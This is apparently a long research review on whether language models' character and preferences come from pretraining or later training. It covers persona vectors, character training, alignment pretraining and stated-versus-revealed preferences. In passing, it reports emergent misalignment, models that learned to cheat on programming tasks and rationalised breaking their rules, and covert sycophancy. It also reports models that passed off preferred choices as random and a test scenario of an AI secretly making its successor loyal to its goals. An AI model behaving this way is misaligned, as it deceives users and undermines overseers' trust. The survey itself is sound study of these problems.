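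*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared tuned models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases with the opinions in their pretraining data, and found a correlation that Ceron and colleagues describe as strong. It found no significant correlation with post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found a very strong one for OLMo 3. Fine-tuning data may contain too little about individual court cases to affect models' opinions on them, but enough general political text to influence their views on welfare or migration.

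A direct test would be to pretrain copies of the same model on several versions of a corpus with different political mixtures, then give every copy identical SFT. Without such a test, the influence of the two stages is hard to separate, especially because other models wrote most of the answers in OLMo 3's SFT data. The strong left-leaning imbalance in that data may come partly from the web text those models were trained on.

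## Does a model's character come from pretraining or from later training?

A model's character, or persona, consists of the traits, values and manner it shows users. Pretraining seems to teach a model to portray many characters, and later training strongly influences which one users see. Researchers disagree about whether later training mainly selects and adjusts one of those characters or can also create traits that none of them had.

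### Learning many characters and selecting one

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), gives the fullest statement of the selection view. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a base model has to learn how different people, fictional characters and AI systems think and talk. Later training then refines the model's version of one character, the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, users mostly interact with this character, so its traits largely explain how a chatbot behaves.

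They don't claim the idea is new. In *Simulators* (2022), Janus, who wrote the early posts on mode collapse, had described language models as simulators of many characters. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction for general readers, recommends that essay and *the void* by the blogger nostalgebraist.

In the strictest version of the theory, each training example works like evidence about who the Assistant is:

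$$P(c\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible character, $P(c)$ is its probability before training, and $P(y\mid x,c)$ is the probability that the character gives answer $y$ to request $x$. Training on an answer favours every character likely to give it, and so also favours those characters' other traits. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but the idea behind it helps explain some surprising results.

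Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because a helpful person might write it if asked. In another experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the 19th century might have.

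Chatbots also sometimes describe themselves as people. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A friendly manner is weaker evidence for the theory, because developers also train for it. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the longer post, the company trains Claude to respond warmly and conversationally.

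Studies of models' internals provide similar evidence. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The direction described in *The Assistant Axis* is also already present in base models. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be one-sided, because researchers may find features from pretraining easier to interpret than features learned later.

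### Could the theory explain the opposite result?

One commenter on a forum copy of *The persona selection model* objected that much of this evidence would have seemed to fit the theory whichever way it came out. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had made the model careless but otherwise harmless, supporters could have said the theory predicted that.

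One of the post's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them give every user full access to a file without anyone asking for it. The author also argued that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning.

The formula shows why that comparison matters. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 98.9 percent for a careful assistant, 1 percent for a careless one and 0.1 percent for a malicious one. If the careful assistant never writes insecure code and the other two are equally likely to, training on such code raises the careless assistant to about 91 percent and the malicious one to about 9 percent. The malicious assistant is still much less likely than the careless one, but about 90 times as likely as before. This roughly matches the author's observation that malicious behaviour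 is rare in these models but more common than in the original models.

However, nobody has measured those starting probabilities, so the theory doesn't predict how large the increase should be. Making predictions before seeing the results, as the commenter suggested, would be a better test. The commenter conceded that the experiment with bird names is harder to explain away, since people who use outdated names are much more likely to have lived in the 19th century.

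### What reinforcement learning could add

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a character learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting parameters have learned to play chess and Go better than any human, with no examples of human play. A language model given enough reinforcement learning might also develop goals that don't belong to the Assistant or to any other character in its pretraining text.

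Marks and colleagues describe several possible relationships between a network and the Assistant character. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature from horror fiction, in which the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch characters until one held the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters did.

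They give two reasons to expect later training to reuse existing characters. Such training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new, and adjusting a character the model can already portray is probably easier than building a new source of goals. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seem to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

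The most detailed case for the contrary view in the forum discussion comes from a commenter who quotes *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In that story, companies first succeed in training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks then gradually distort this character until it is unrecognisable. The meaning of "honest" might shift, for example, so that honesty interferes less with finishing a task. The commenter expects the Assistant itself to change, without a separate alien mind taking over, so the dispute is partly about how far a character can change before it stops being a selected one.

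Another commenter suggested that GPT-4o's unhealthy relationships with some users may have no counterpart in pretraining text and may instead come from training for engagement. This is plausible but hard to check without access to OpenAI's checkpoints.

Some evidence shows that later training adds something new. Studies of models' internal features have found a few that exist only in tuned models, less than 1 percent in one case. These often relate to refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. Even a small number of features could have a large effect on what users see.

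Marks and colleagues also found a preference that appeared only after tuning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether to give it a task it usually prefers or a harmful one it usually avoids. The text stopped just before the result, while the user was still speaking. In the example they print, the model continued with the result that led to its preferred task 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. They found the same bias across 50 versions, which used different tasks and swapped heads and tails. The base model usually gave each result a probability of around 50 percent.

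In an online comment, Dumas interprets this as the Assistant character influencing text outside its turn. Marks and colleagues also consider that explanation, but the network could also have goals of its own that match the Assistant's, or have learned to predict that events will turn out as the Assistant prefers. All three explanations involve a change during later training. The test doesn't show whether the preferences themselves are new, because the base model has no settled Assistant character whose preferences could affect the coin.

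Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their theory explains. They did not notice the theory becoming less useful in 2025, when companies greatly increased later training, but they think further increases could make it less useful.

### When do character traits appear inside a model?

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. To calculate one, researchers collect some text in which the model expresses the trait and some in which it expresses the opposite. For each text, they record the activity at one layer of the network, which is a long list of numbers, and average it over the tokens the model wrote. The persona vector is the difference between the averages for the two groups:

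$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

If the average activity were $(3, 1)$ with the trait and $(1, 1)$ without it, the vector $v$ would be $(2, 0)$, because the two groups differ only in the first number. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activity as a steering vector should make the trait stronger.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied this method to 17 checkpoints of the OLMo 3 7B base model for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They replaced instructions to the model with a description of a character called Alex, for example as someone who intends to cause harm, and had the model finish a sentence about what Alex would do with a lost wallet. A judge model discarded continuations that made no sense or didn't express the trait.

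The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. At earlier checkpoints, the model couldn't write well enough for the method to work, so some directions may have existed sooner. Humour developed more slowly and was still hard to strengthen at the end. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, which suggests that merely disturbing the model didn't produce the results.

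Vectors from early in pretraining also worked on the tuned checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues pooled the SFT model's results for all vectors from checkpoints with less than 100 billion tokens of training, about 1.6 percent of the total, and found that these vectors could already steer it. They still had some effect after DPO and reinforcement learning, though later vectors generally worked better. The results were similar for Apertus, a multilingual model, except that its vectors for evil hardly affected the tuned model unless they came from after about 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens.

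Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that later training "only tunes its volume". Several of their results suggest a weaker conclusion:

- The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vectors from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the directions changed a great deal.
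- Descriptions, dialogues and stories produced three vectors for evil with cosine similarities below 0.5 to one another, yet each could make the model's text more evil. A vector that works is therefore not necessarily the one the model normally uses.
- The effect was sometimes small even with a strong push. With an added vector half as long as the model's typical activity, the average rating for evil rose from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100 on prompts describing Alex.

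They also report that later training suppressed the traits mainly at DPO, citing the smaller effect of steering after that stage. But they measured that effect as the difference between the steered and unsteered model, which can shrink either because the trait is harder to bring out or because the unsteered model already shows it more often. DPO nearly tripled how often OLMo 3 gave in to brief objections, so the smaller steering effect for sycophancy doesn't show that the model became less sycophantic.

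OLMo 3's finished model isn't normally evil, although steering it with a vector for evil can make its responses more so. Finding a direction for a trait in a base model shows that the model can represent the trait, and successful steering shows that this representation can affect what the model writes. Neither result explains why the assistant does or doesn't display the trait without steering.

### Truth carries over, but refusal mostly doesn't

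Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used the same kind of subtraction to compare base and tuned models. They found a truthfulness direction in each model from the difference in its activity between true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's direction identified true statements in the tuned models about as accurately as the tuned models' own directions, with a difference of no more than 4 points on any of six sets of statements. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the tuned models' true-or-false answers as effectively as using their own directions.

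To find a direction for refusal, Du and colleagues compared each model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction was very different from those of the tuned models. The table shows how often two tuned models refused harmless requests when the researchers added each direction to the models' activity.

| Added direction | Tulu 3 SFT model | Meta's Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
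| None | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 85% | 8% |
| From the Tulu 3 SFT model | 100% | 98% |
| From Meta's Instruct model | Not tested | 100% |

The base model's direction had a large effect on the Tulu 3 model but almost none on Meta's. Two organisations trained these models separately from the same base, yet the Tulu 3 direction worked almost perfectly on Meta's model. Perhaps refusal tends to develop similarly when later training starts from the same base model, even with different data.

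The base model may still have some concept of refusing, since it already refused about a fifth of harmful requests. The comparison may also have picked up topic instead of refusal, because topic could be the main difference between harmful and harmless requests in a model that rarely refuses. Comparing refusals with other answers to the same requests would be a cleaner way to find a refusal direction.

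The truthfulness result has a similar limit, because a model can represent which statements are true without having an honest character, just as a novelist who knows the facts can write a liar. Studies that change the training are better suited to finding out why an assistant has its character.

### Training a character on purpose

Companies have deliberately shaped their assistants' characters for years. Anthropic wrote in *Claude's character* in June 2024 that it wanted traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. It trained for them with a version of Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers according to written principles, but has not published the full method. OpenAI also tried to train a particular manner, using a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality.

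Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of such a method. They gave 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For each character, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Training then had two stages:

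1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered requests while following the constitution. These became the chosen answers for DPO, and the smaller model's ordinary answers became the rejected ones.
2. The newly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. SFT on this text then reinforced the character.

One experiment tested whether the model was only playing a role by adding instructions, such as telling it to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A separate classifier then guessed the character from the answer. Characters created by a system prompt often disappeared after these instructions, while trained ones usually remained. Steering with internal directions worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and it often made the answers exaggerated or incoherent.

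In another test, the original model answered a request in its usual style, and the character-trained model then continued the conversation. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the trained character, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

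The second stage clearly helped, but self-reflection may not be the reason. The stage also gave the model more training, as well as practice with ten-turn conversations, which may especially help when a test begins partway through a conversation. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount and source of the text used in this stage. A simple control would replace that text with the same number of conversations written by GLM 4.5 Air.

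They also measured how similar the three models' trait preferences were. They repeatedly had each model choose one of two traits and express it without naming it, then used a judge to identify the choice. They chose this method over personality questionnaires because a model's answers may not match its behaviour. Before the models were trained on the loving constitution, their rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.87.

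Later training can therefore make models with different pretraining much more alike in character. But all three learned from GLM 4.5 Air, which also judged their choices, so some of the agreement may reflect how that model interprets "a loving assistant". The models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their original characters came from pretraining.

### Adding well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data

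If the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, developers should be able to change it by changing the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by comparing four base models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

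Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. In one example, an AI could secretly make its successor loyal to its own goals. Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in the main questions, but none to match a second set of questions. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Main questions | Questions without matching documents |
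|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to the second set of questions. But both sets came from writing about AI safety and used the same format, so the results may not apply to an assistant doing long tasks.

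All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on OLMo 3's recipe. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time on the main questions, and the model with extra examples of good behaviour did so 9 percent of the time. Because the later training was identical, the gap is much better evidence of a lasting effect from pretraining than finding a persona vector in a base model. But the post-training safety data mostly covered misuse by users, not the kinds of situation in the test. SFT that covered those situations might have removed much of the gap.

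After SFT and DPO, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour chose bad actions less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning more about bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target. A base model's tendencies therefore don't always predict how the finished assistant will compare with others.

The documents also didn't need to appear early. Tice and colleagues trained another model on ordinary text and added documents about good behaviour only in a final phase of 1 billion tokens. After SFT and DPO, it chose bad actions 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had received about ten times as many of these documents throughout pretraining. The documents' content seems to matter more than whether the model is trained on them from the start.

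### Does the character survive reinforcement learning?

Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, and other results from 2026 differ on whether the effects of earlier training last. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) summarises several of them. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the effects of training on documents about a constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that some effects of midtraining on AI behaviour did not last through later training for ability. Baines and colleagues found that a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data could erase such effects.

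Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when the later reward conflicts with the character. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution using documents, SFT and reinforcement learning. Two of its five rules were preferences the original model didn't have, one for six cheeses common in America over six European ones and the other for America generally. The other rules were about honesty, avoiding harm and not cheating on evaluations. After this training, the models almost always chose the favoured cheeses and American companies.

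Further reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for breaking one of the other rules. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the new reward didn't conflict with the constitution, and even when some of the training still rewarded following it. So reinforcement learning can weaken a taste without any reward against it.

Rules held up less well when the new training rewarded the models for breaking them. In one experiment, the models were rewarded for answering harmful requests that appeared in a particular format. Halfway through, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for gpt-oss-20b after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. In another experiment, the models learned to cheat on programming tasks despite the rule against it.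 But on very different tasks, such as writing a thank-you note scored by how many words like "grateful" it contained, they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b.

The character-trained models seemed to retain their rules. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, their written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply to the request, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss-20b. This looks like a small version of the distortion in *AI 2027*, in which a model keeps its principles in name while their meaning changes. It isn't clear evidence against the persona selection model, though, because pretraining text often depicts people who make excuses for breaking their own rules, and Marks and colleagues could describe the change as a shift towards that kind of character.

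## Do a model's stated preferences match what it does?

Most evidence on where a model's tastes come from is its answers to questions, such as which shoe it would pick or whether it supports immigration. A training stage could change those answers without changing what the model chooses when the choice has an effect, or do the reverse. Suppose a model says half the time that it would rather write a poem than sort a list, and SFT raises that to 80 percent. When the model has to do one of the two, it still picks the poem half the time. DPO then leaves what it says unchanged but raises how often it picks the poem to 70 percent. A researcher who only asks questions would attribute the taste to SFT, and one who only records choices would attribute it to DPO.

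Stated and revealed preferences are hard to separate in a system that acts mostly by writing text. For example, the brand recommendations that Parikh studied are stated preferences, but they could also affect what a user buys. It helps to check whether a preference appears only in answers to a questionnaire or also in the model's advice, the tasks it chooses and how well it does them.

### Personality questionnaires

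*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, using two questionnaires that psychologists use with people. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control and the ability to pursue goals. The study collected 27 answers to each item under varied prompts and temperatures.

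The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. Their answers also varied less on every trait except agreeableness, and their traits were related to one another more like they are in people. For example, higher neuroticism went with lower self-regulation in the tuned models, but the base models showed no reliable link.

The size of these changes is less clear. Han and colleagues say that tuned models were about 1.5 standard deviations more open, but this seems to misread a regression coefficient of 1.48. The regression used trait scores to predict whether a model was tuned, so the coefficient means that the odds that a model was tuned were about 4.4 times as high for each additional standard deviation of openness. It doesn't measure the difference in openness between the two groups.

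Base models also often fail to answer multiple-choice questions meaningfully, so some of the change may come from models learning to use the rating scale during tuning. The researchers compared only base and finished models, so they can't say whether SFT or later training changed the self-descriptions. One of their six pairs was OLMo 2, which has public checkpoints from the stages in between, so a follow-up could test this.

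For the second part of the study, they used only tuned models: the same six and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They adapted several tasks from psychology:

- To measure risk-taking, they had the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some cards earn points and others lose them.
- To measure stereotyping, they had it match names from two social groups with positive and negative words.
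- To measure honesty, they had it answer factual questions, say how confident it was, and then review its answer and rate its confidence again.
- To measure sycophancy, they checked whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50 percent by chance. Agreement was higher in some large models, including GPT-4o (68 percent) and Qwen3 235B (82 percent), but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

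Changing how models described themselves didn't reliably change their behaviour either. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Telling models to have more self-control had no significant effect on their risk-taking.

The links between traits and behaviour are weak partly because Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, using differences between its repeated runs. A model that always called itself cautious and always played cautiously would show no correlation, because neither measure would vary. Tuning had made most of the self-reports more stable, which left less variation to analyse. The 24 percent figure is well above the 5 percent that chance would usually produce, so the self-reports may contain some information about behaviour, even if human psychology is a poor guide to how to interpret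 that information.

### Asking about the exact behaviour

In a later study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, much of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) point out that broad personality traits predict specific actions only weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were about to test, such as how carefully the model intended to play the card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

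The table shows the correlations between what the models reported and what they did, first when the questions and the task were in the same conversation and then when they were in separate ones.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

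Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about a model's behaviour, whether the questions and the task were in the same conversation or separate ones. More specific questions predicted behaviour much better within one conversation, but the sycophancy result suggests that asking the questions influenced the behaviour. Models gave similar answers about sycophancy whether or not the task followed, but behaved completely differently in the task when the questions came first. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive overall link between answers and behaviour across separate conversations.

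Oddly, the link for stereotypes was negative, so a stronger stated intention to avoid bias tended to come with more biased behaviour. Each model's behaviour was almost identical across conversations, and Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training shaped both the stated intention and the bias. If so, the same training could make a model sound less biased while making it act more biased, but their study doesn't include the checkpoints needed to test this.

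Another possible explanation for the weak results is that the questions were written for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a 300-item questionnaire around things language models do and gave it to 25 models, but their answers didn't predict their behaviour either.

### Advice, refusals and effort

Preferences for particular things give a clearer test than personality traits. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models from two unnamed companies. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in every pair drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and built a ranking from the answers. They also had the models rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

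They then tested whether these preferences predicted what the models did in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Rank correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to choose | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to earn a donation | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear link in two |

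The result for advice is very consistent, but the advice and preference questions are almost the same. The pairwise advice matched the pairwise preferences more closely than the models' own direct rankings did. A model may be making one judgement about which recipient is better and giving it in both answers. The result is still useful because users receive the advice, but it doesn't show that the preference influences other kinds of behaviour.

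All five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they liked less, though this bears a little less directly on whether stated preferences match behaviour. Their preferences may have caused the refusals, or training may have taught the models to be wary of controversial organisations, which would both lower those organisations' rankings and cause refusals. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause.

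The reading test measured effort. A user told the model that each correct answer would help win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. A third model showed signs of the opposite pattern.

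On harder tasks that involved using software tools, success rates did not differ significantly between the five most and five least preferred recipients. But these tests couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one in the reading test. With five attempts per task for each recipient, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the 53 general tasks and 7 points for the 16 cybersecurity tasks, if half the attempts succeeded and all were independent.

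*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models produce better work when it serves an outcome they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imagined competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low in earlier choices, such as saving lives in a particular country. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

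Urging the models to do well had a much larger effect, and judges chose that work 76.8 percent of the time. The models could therefore improve their work, and the judges could detect the improvement. Promising to fund something generally harmful made the work worse, so consequences can affect quality. But although the models ranked ordinary outcomes coherently, those preferences didn't act as an incentive.

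Preferences can affect behaviour in less obvious ways. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then separately asked them to choose randomly between two activities for a user. The GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, tended to choose the activities they had said they liked, but mostly presented the choice as random. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

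Stated and revealed preferences can also differ in a consistent direction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models expressed more concern for other people and the environment when asked directly than their choices in games suggested. In the games, they gave more weight to their own payoff.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

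In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models from ten companies a choice between two tasks. Each model had to start on the task it picked, so the choice had a consequence. They randomised the order of the options and corrected for models that favoured one position.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks had the same output length, models generally chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

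In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions. To create these, Wang and colleagues let models write freely, then used a language model to write questions that would lead to similar answers. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, often by a wide margin.

The models also ranked other kinds of question similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models. They liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. With other features held constant, a model would choose such a question over an ordinary one only about 14 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids an awkward truth by answering a different question.

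Agreement was weaker in a third experiment with professional tasks, where the typical correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6. Scientific and technical work ranked highest, and real estate ranked lowest. The researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but didn't tell the models about this limit before they chose.

### Do training objectives explain these preferences?

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent: training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers want models to do tedious work and often reward them for it, so a dislike of it seems to go against the models' training. Leisure questions also have little obvious connection to the coding and customer requests that developers care about.

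This argument assumes that rewarding a model for doing a task should make it like the task. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a correct list of temperatures more likely than an incorrect one, without teaching the model to choose listing temperatures over writing metaphors. So a model can be trained to do tedious tasks well and still dislike them.

Training for correctness might cause the dislike of tedious tasks. If a model gets each conversion right 99 percent of the time, it has a 45 percent chance of completing 80 without a mistake, but only a 20 percent chance of completing 160. A model that had learned to avoid mistakes would therefore have a reason to choose the shorter list, but not to choose fewer metaphors. Wang and colleagues could test this by comparing tedious tasks on which models make different numbers of errors.

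Models may prefer the leisure questions because of how the researchers made them. The questions call for the kind of text that models already tend to write, so a model that favours its most probable kind of answer would choose them. Models also preferred well-written questions, and a language model wrote all the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. Rewriting the Quora questions in the same style would show how much the writing affects the models' choices.

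Later training may encourage this kind of text too. When models could write about anything, a judge model described 84 percent of their essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common topics. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to be curious and thoughtful, and other developers may give their models a similar manner by training them on chatbot text or rewarding reflective answers. One of these stages could have caused a taste for leisure without anyone intending it.

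Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test which preferences come from pretraining without a comparison with base models. Their evidence supports the claim that finished models share some preferences that developers probably didn't intend, but it doesn't rule out that training objectives produced them. The comparison would be possible for at least one model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, because its base model is public and Tulu 3 provides separate SFT and DPO checkpoints built on it.

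### Can a model's activity show what it likes?

One study did include a pretrained model, although it didn't measure that model's own choices. The forum post *models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) describes an experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. The model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 10,000. The choices gave each task a score $\mu$, so that

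$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B)=\Phi(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model chooses each task half the time. If A's score is one point higher, the model chooses A about 84 percent of the time.

The next step was to train a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's score from the model's internal activity:

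$$\hat{\mu}=w^\top x+b$$

where $x$ is the activity at one layer after the model has read a single task, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Like a persona vector, $w$ is a direction in the model's activity, but it comes from choices instead of examples of a trait.

The probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the scores of new tasks. But a probe could predict many of Gemma's choices by detecting only the topic. If Gemma likes mathematics, for example, the probe could simply recognise mathematics problems, without detecting anything like a preference. To test this, the study left one topic at a time out of the probe's training and predicted scores within that topic. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.82.

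A probe trained on the pretrained version's activity also predicted the tuned model's choices, with a correlation of 0.63 on left-out topics. This shows only that the pretrained model's activity contained information related to the tuned model's preferences, not that the pretrained model had the same preferences. The tuned model's advantage was largest for harmful requests, security, mathematics and coding, which are all common targets of later training.

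One commenter on the post considered the original control too weak. That control, a small model that represents the meaning of a text, had reached only 0.35. The study's author then tried a much larger text model, which predicted the choices nearly as well as the pretrained version of Gemma. The pretrained model's result may therefore mostly reflect a good description of the task.

The other objection was that the probe used activity at a marker that begins the assistant's reply, and the pretrained model had not learned to use that marker. Later training may have taught Gemma to gather information about the task there. The author agreed that the comparison couldn't distinguish this from the development of preferences.

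There is better evidence that the tuned model's probe detects more than topics. When researchers told the model in a prompt that it loved or hated something, such as cheese, the probe's scores for related tasks changed in line with the model's choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with the stronger text model as a control. Under an ordinary prompt, both probes rated harmless tasks above harmful ones. When Gemma played an evil character, Gemma's probe reversed that order, but the text model's probe did not.

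Gilg and colleagues also changed Gemma's choices by adding the probe's direction to the model's activity on one task and subtracting it on the other. This moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1 percent to 99 percent. The same method had no comparable effect on a much larger Qwen model, so it may not work across models.

The results could mean that pretraining teaches a model to describe tasks and later training connects those descriptions to its choices. They could also mean that a base model represents what different characters would like and later training selects one of them. Researchers would have to measure the base model's choices too to distinguish these explanations.

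### What a test across stages would need

No published study appears to have compared stated preferences with choices between tasks at every stage of one model's training. Han and colleagues tested behaviour only after tuning, and Wang and colleagues tested only finished models. Liu and colleagues compared several training paths but measured answers to opinion polls. Slama and colleagues say that finding the point in training at which preferences begin to affect behaviour would need a dedicated study.

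Such a study could use the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 or Tulu 3. At each checkpoint, researchers would ask the model which of two tasks it prefers, then offer it the same pair in a separate conversation and have it do the task it picks. They would have to select the tasks before seeing which ones the finished model prefers, and show each pair in both orders.

The base model would again be the hardest to test. Researchers could use a few-shot prompt with rotating examples of someone choosing a task and completing it. They would also need to confirm that the model does the task it names. Otherwise, a change at SFT might only mean that the model has learned to follow the format.

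Retraining could show why a model's stated preferences and its choices change. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model on statements that it enjoys poetry and another on choosing poetry tasks without mentioning enjoyment. They could then test whether either kind of training affects both what the model says it prefers and what it chooses.

The research on OLMo 3's values tracked which values its answers favoured at each training stage, but didn't compare them with what the model said it valued. DPO made OLMo 3 7B give in to brief objections far more often, but nobody seems to have asked the SFT and DPO checkpoints to predict how they would respond. Asking them in separate conversations would be an easy way to find out whether DPO changed the model's description of itself along with its behaviour.
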